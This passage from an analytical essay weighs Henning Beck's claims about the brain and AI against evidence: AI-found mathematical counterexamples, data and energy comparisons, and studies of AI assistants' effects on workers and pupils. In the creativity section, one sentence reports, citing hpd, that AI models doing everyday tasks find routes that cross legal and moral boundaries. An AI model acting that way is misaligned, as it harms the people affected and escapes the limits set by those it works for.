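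Beck goes too far on rewards. According to the handout, they undermine mental performance and destroy people's inner drive. Mangion found a similar argument in *Scatterbrain*, covering praise as well as money. In 1999, Edward Deci and colleagues combined 128 experiments and found that expected rewards such as money reduced people's interest in tasks they already enjoyed. Praise tended to increase it, and rewards did little harm when the task was boring. A teacher who followed Beck strictly might give up rewards that work.

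According to Bookbot, the book's main claim is that people can store knowledge permanently only once they have understood how it fits together. People do remember a text far better when they can make sense of it. But most adults can recite a nursery rhyme or a multiplication table that they learned by repetition, and many have forgotten a proof that they once understood. People also need some knowledge before they can understand how it fits together. A pupil can't see how the causes of a war are connected without knowing some of them.

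### From the brain to better decisions

In *12 Gesetze der Dummheit*, Beck (2023) moved from the brain to politics. He asks why society makes such slow progress on climate change, the energy transition and digitalisation when it has plenty of good ideas. He attributes this to twelve thinking errors that lead people to act wrongly or not at all. He remains optimistic, arguing that people never make the perfect decision but can still get better, and that they are more capable of solving problems than they suspect.

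This is in tension with *Irren ist nützlich*, where Beck presented many errors of thought as hidden strengths. Both views can be true, since a mental shortcut that helps in a supermarket may do harm in a parliament, but then whether an error is useful depends on the situation. The newer argument also doesn't account for disagreements that could remain even if everyone thought clearly. Energy policy moves slowly partly because people disagree about who should pay and who should have a power line near their house.

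*Besser denken* is the most practical of the books. Beck presents it as a crash course in focusing, understanding and deciding, for people who face too much information and increasingly complex problems. According to Bookbot, it contains strategies for beginners and experts, up to what Beck calls the "Champions League" of thinking. Beck had already been giving some of this advice for years, such as spending two hours without a phone and taking breaks between periods of learning.

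Beck was more modest in 2017, when he warned readers on the first page of *Irren ist nützlich* that the book would not help them think faster or concentrate better. His later promise doesn't have to contradict his attack on brain jogging, because a strategy for a particular task differs from an exercise that supposedly strengthens the whole mind. Putting the phone in another room, for example, reduces interruptions whether or not the brain has improved. But the more general the promise, the more it needs the kind of test that brain jogging failed, in which people must improve at something they haven't practised.

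## Speaking, consulting and the comparison of brain and AI

Beck moved into business within months of his doctorate. According to London Speaker Bureau, he completed an International Diploma in Project Management at the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2013. He helped start-ups in Silicon Valley become more innovative until the end of that year.

Other biographies shorten this account. The author note in *12 Gesetze der Dummheit* describes Beck as working at the university, and so does *Henning Beck*, a speaker page by the conference organiser nextMedia.Hamburg. The biography by Digital X, a German business event, says he "moved to" Berkeley and mentions tech firms instead of start-ups. These versions suggest a research post to anyone who knows that Beck is a neuroscientist. The longer version is probably right, since an agency has no reason to describe a research job as a course.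 A second agency, Premium Speakers, also describes a diploma followed by work with start-ups, and a bookseller's page, *Books by Henning Beck*, mentions only the diploma. The course must have been short, because Beck took his doctoral exam in September 2012. London Speaker Bureau names none of the start-ups, so it is hard to tell what his advice achieved.

His later link to research, through the Scene Grammar Lab in Frankfurt, is less clear. This psychology group studies how people use their knowledge of ordinary scenes, such as that a pot belongs on a stove, to find and recognise things. In 2016 Beck told TÜV NORD that he was working on how the brain recognises objects, and described experiments that track small children's eye movements. That would fit the lab's research, but he mentioned no study of his own. Premium Speakers calls him "still regularly active in research projects", which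 could mean anything from running experiments to giving occasional advice. The biographies by London Speaker Bureau, nextMedia.Hamburg and Digital X mention neither the lab nor any publication from it.

### Talks, columns and broadcasts

London Speaker Bureau offers Beck as a speaker on where creativity comes from, how the brain compares with AI, how learning differs from understanding, and why errors are useful. He also runs workshops and advises companies on how to organise work and learning. He writes a print column for the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche*, provides video commentary for the internet portal web.de, and is a weekly interview guest on Deutschlandfunk Nova, a public radio station aimed at younger listeners.

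AI is now the main subject of Beck's talks. On 12 November 2026 he was due to speak on "Our Brain in the Age of AI" at a 500-euro conference for media managers in Hamburg. Six days later he gave the keynote "Gehirn vs. KI" ("brain versus AI") in Vienna's museum of technology. Admission was free, and the event had drawn more than 1,300 guests the year before, according to Stadt Wien's *Digital Days 2026* (2026).

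*The brain works with 20 watts*, an interview with the reinsurance company Munich Re, shows how Beck turns research into advice. He begins with the familiar experience of having good ideas while cycling, hiking or cooking. He gives the technical term, mind wandering, and links it to the default mode network, a group of brain regions that become more active when people have no particular task. He adds that letting the mind drift is powerful if you have already been thinking about a problem.

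The condition is well chosen because it matches the design of Baird's experiment on creative breaks, although Murray's group could not reproduce its result. The brain network adds less than it seems to, because the same regions are active when people remember a holiday or worry about money. Activity there therefore doesn't indicate that someone is about to have a good idea. Beck also said that many people have good ideas on aeroplanes, where they can't use their phones. That may be true, but he presented it with the same "we know" as the neuroscience, so a listener would have trouble telling an established finding from a hunch.

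### From rivalry to good thinking

Beck's most recent remarks on AI come from an interview with the Austrian technology site futurezone before the Vienna keynote. Alex Januschewsky, a communications consultant who advises small firms on AI, summarised and criticised the interview in *Henning Beck und KI* (2026). The table separates what Beck said from advertisements and headlines others wrote about him, including Digital X's announcement *Gehirn vs. Künstliche Intelligenz*.

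| Date | Claim | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI is "highly overrated", and computers cannot be creative "by definition" | Beck, to TÜV NORD |
| 2017 | AI will not achieve creativity even in 100 years | The blurb of *Irren ist nützlich* |
| Undated | A machine more intelligent than a human is "conceivable in theory" | Beck, to Munich Re |
| March 2026 | A toddler beats every deep learning algorithm | Digital X, announcing his talk |
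| November 2026 | AI makes clever people cleverer and stupid people stupider | futurezone's headline |
| November 2026 | It matters whether an idea is well thought out, not who had it | Beck, as summarised by Januschewsky |

The boldest claims in 2026 come from people other than Beck. Januschewsky explains that Beck was talking about behaviour, although the futurezone headline sounds like a statement about intelligence. In this account, people who use AI uncritically become easier to manipulate, while those who use it critically understand more. The journalist Dirk von Gehlen suggested "thought by hand" as a seal of quality for human work. Beck would prefer "well thought", whether the idea came from a person, a machine or both.

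Beck's view has changed since 2016, when he called the computers of the day "just plain stupid". He now accepts that AI makes intelligent work cheaper, and argues that cheap work no longer earns money. He says critical questioning and creativity remain scarce, so his economic argument still relies on creativity being hard for AI, which was also the point of the 2017 forecast. He also complains that society spent forty years training people to behave like machines.

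### Creativity and the mathematics of 2026

According to the blurb, human creativity would stay ahead of AI until at least 2117. Mathematics is a good field for testing this claim, because others can check whether a result is new and correct.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in an evenly spaced row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does somewhat better, and conjectured that no arrangement could improve on it by much. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

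The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one set of coordinates into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens space, and according to the conjecture, a second polynomial map can always undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

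Tao's remark counts against Beck's old description of computers as "stupid at high speed". A machine that only calculated quickly could only have found the answer by trying one possibility after another. By October, AI had solved hundreds of the most demanding mathematical problems, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a symposium report by the German news service hpd.

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is new and either useful or fitting. By that standard, the forecast proved wrong about ninety years before the end of the period it covered.

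If Beck fell back on his own definition of creativity as breaking rules, he would also exclude much of human mathematics, because a proof must obey the rules of logic. The definition also no longer separates people from machines. According to hpd, AI models carrying out everyday tasks find ways that cross legal and moral boundaries, and nobody would call a model creative just for that.

Beck could give a better answer, which is that people chose the problems. He told TÜV NORD that a computer can win at chess but only people can invent a new form of it. For games in general, this was already doubtful, because in 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi had invented Yavalath, a board game in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses. Beck also said he would not worry until a computer took up *World of Warcraft* because it was more fun than chess. That would show that the machine had its own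 preferences, but it could be creative without them, just as a composer who works only on commission can be.

### The toddler and the algorithm

According to its announcement, the March talk would explain "why a toddler beats every deep learning algorithm". Deep learning trains networks of many layers of simple artificial neurons, usually on very large amounts of data. The claim is wrong as a statement about overall ability, because no toddler can translate a contract, write a program or disprove a conjecture by Erdős.

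Beck told TÜV NORD that computers needed tens of thousands of pictures to recognise a cat with 70 percent probability, while his two-year-old neighbour was certain after seeing one. The 70 percent figure was already out of date. It resembles a result from 2012, when Google researchers showed a network ten million unlabelled images from videos and one of its units learned to detect cats with about 75 percent accuracy. By 2015, the best networks trained on labelled pictures could sort photographs into a thousand categories, with the right one among their first five guesses more than 96 percent of the time.

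They still needed over a million pictures to do it, and Beck is right that children get much further with much less data. The gap in data remains large for language. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion word fragments, while a thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, so the model had roughly 100,000 times as much language to learn from.

Machines may not need so much data. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of six months and two years. The recordings covered about one percent of his waking hours. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures to choose from, the network picked the right one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures did only slightly better on the same test. A two-year-old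 knows far more than these few dozen words, but the experiment shows that a network can begin to connect words with objects using one child's experience.

Learning from a single example is a separate ability, and Beck's claim about it has not held up well. He told Munich Re that people can use a new word such as "Brexit" or "Teuro", a German pun on *teuer* (expensive) and "euro", after hearing it once, and that computer systems at the time could not. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues told the language model GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and it used the invented word sensibly in a sentence. GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, though a two-year-old who recognises a smoke detector has also had two years of practice at seeing. The model retained the new word only during the conversation, but most of the toddlers in Horst and Samuelson's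 study soon forgot theirs too.

Beck makes two further arguments for the brain in the Munich Re interview. The first is that it has vastly more possible states than there are atoms in the universe. The same is true of almost any computer, and the number of states is a poor guide to what a system can do with them. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰, while a memory of only 34 bytes has 2²⁷² possible states, or about 10⁸².

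The second argument concerns energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, while AI, Beck said, needs entire data centres to recognise a penguin from ten million images. But the data centre is needed to train the network, which can then recognise the penguin on a phone. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as the brain uses in 43 seconds. That figure leaves out training, and long tasks use far more. The brain still uses remarkably little energy, but using more does not make a machine less intelligent.

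### Does Beck reassure too soon?

When TÜV NORD asked in 2016 whether technology would make our brains slower and more complacent, Beck called the idea an illusion. Ten years later he gave futurezone much the same answer. According to Januschewsky, he said technology has never led people to think less and has always brought more work and new problems. But Deutschlandfunk's *Wissenschaftler warnen* (2026) reported in October that some other researchers fear mental abilities could wither without a "cognitive workout".

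Januschewsky agrees with much of what Beck says but thinks Beck reassures people too soon. He thinks AI makes people's results more alike while the differences in their abilities grow. An offer to a customer may look equally good whoever wrote it, but a lack of skill becomes a problem when the AI makes a mistake and nobody in the firm can spot it. He builds software with an AI coding tool and says he notices its mistakes only because he learned programming on a home computer in the 1980s.

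The first half of his argument has strong support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff who received an AI assistant. Januschewsky cites their working paper, in which 5,179 workers solved 14 percent more problems per hour on average, and novices and weaker workers solved 34 percent more. In the version published in 2025, the three researchers reported an average gain of 15 percent among 5,172 workers. They also found that the best and most experienced workers became only slightly faster, and that the quality of their work fell a little.

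Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern among 758 consultants. With GPT-4, those who had been below average improved by 43 percent and those above average by 17 percent. Two consultants who started at 4 and 6 points would therefore end at about 5.7 and 7, narrowing the gap between them from 2 points to about 1.3. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

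Taken literally, futurezone's headline reverses these results, because the weaker workers gained most. But Beck could cite an experiment in Kenya that found the opposite. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser on their phones. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while weaker ones did about 8 percent worse. Both groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed and how they put it into practice, which is very close to Beck's point. A support worker can often send a suggested reply unchanged, whereas a shopkeeper has to judge whether a suggestion suits the shop.

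The evidence that abilities diverge is weaker. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025. Those who trusted AI more for a task reported less critical thinking, while those who trusted themselves more reported more. The workers described their own effort, and the survey could not show which came first. Some may have checked less because the task was easy and the AI was usually right. Januschewsky acknowledges that this was not a measurement. He is similarly careful about a small MIT study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, which could mean that they were learning less, or only that they were doing less work at that moment.

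Brynjolfsson and his co-authors even have evidence against Januschewsky. When the assistant broke down for a while, workers who had been using it still solved problems faster than they had before using it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

In the most direct test of the question, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Pupils whose version gave hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had never had AI. Beck is therefore right that the effect depends on how people use the technology. But the pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less, so they had no reason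 to change how they used it.

This is why Januschewsky's most useful objection is that Beck appeals to the attitude of the individual, when firms need a structure for checking what AI produces. He points out that since July 2026 Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required firms to take measures that promote their staff's competence with AI, though it guarantees no particular level. He has an interest in this conclusion because he sells such advice, much as Beck sells talks about the strengths of the brain. But the Turkish pupils benefited from a better-designed tool without anyone having to persuade them to think more critically.

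The two also disagree about King Thamus's warning, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing will make people forgetful. Beck takes comfort from how that turned out. Januschewsky replies that writing only took over storage, while a language model also takes over weighing, structuring and drawing conclusions. He compares this to satellite navigation, which makes society more mobile but leaves some drivers unable to find their way home without it. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot fit another of Thamus's fears rather well, namely that readers would seem wise without being so and would believe they knew things they had never properly learned.
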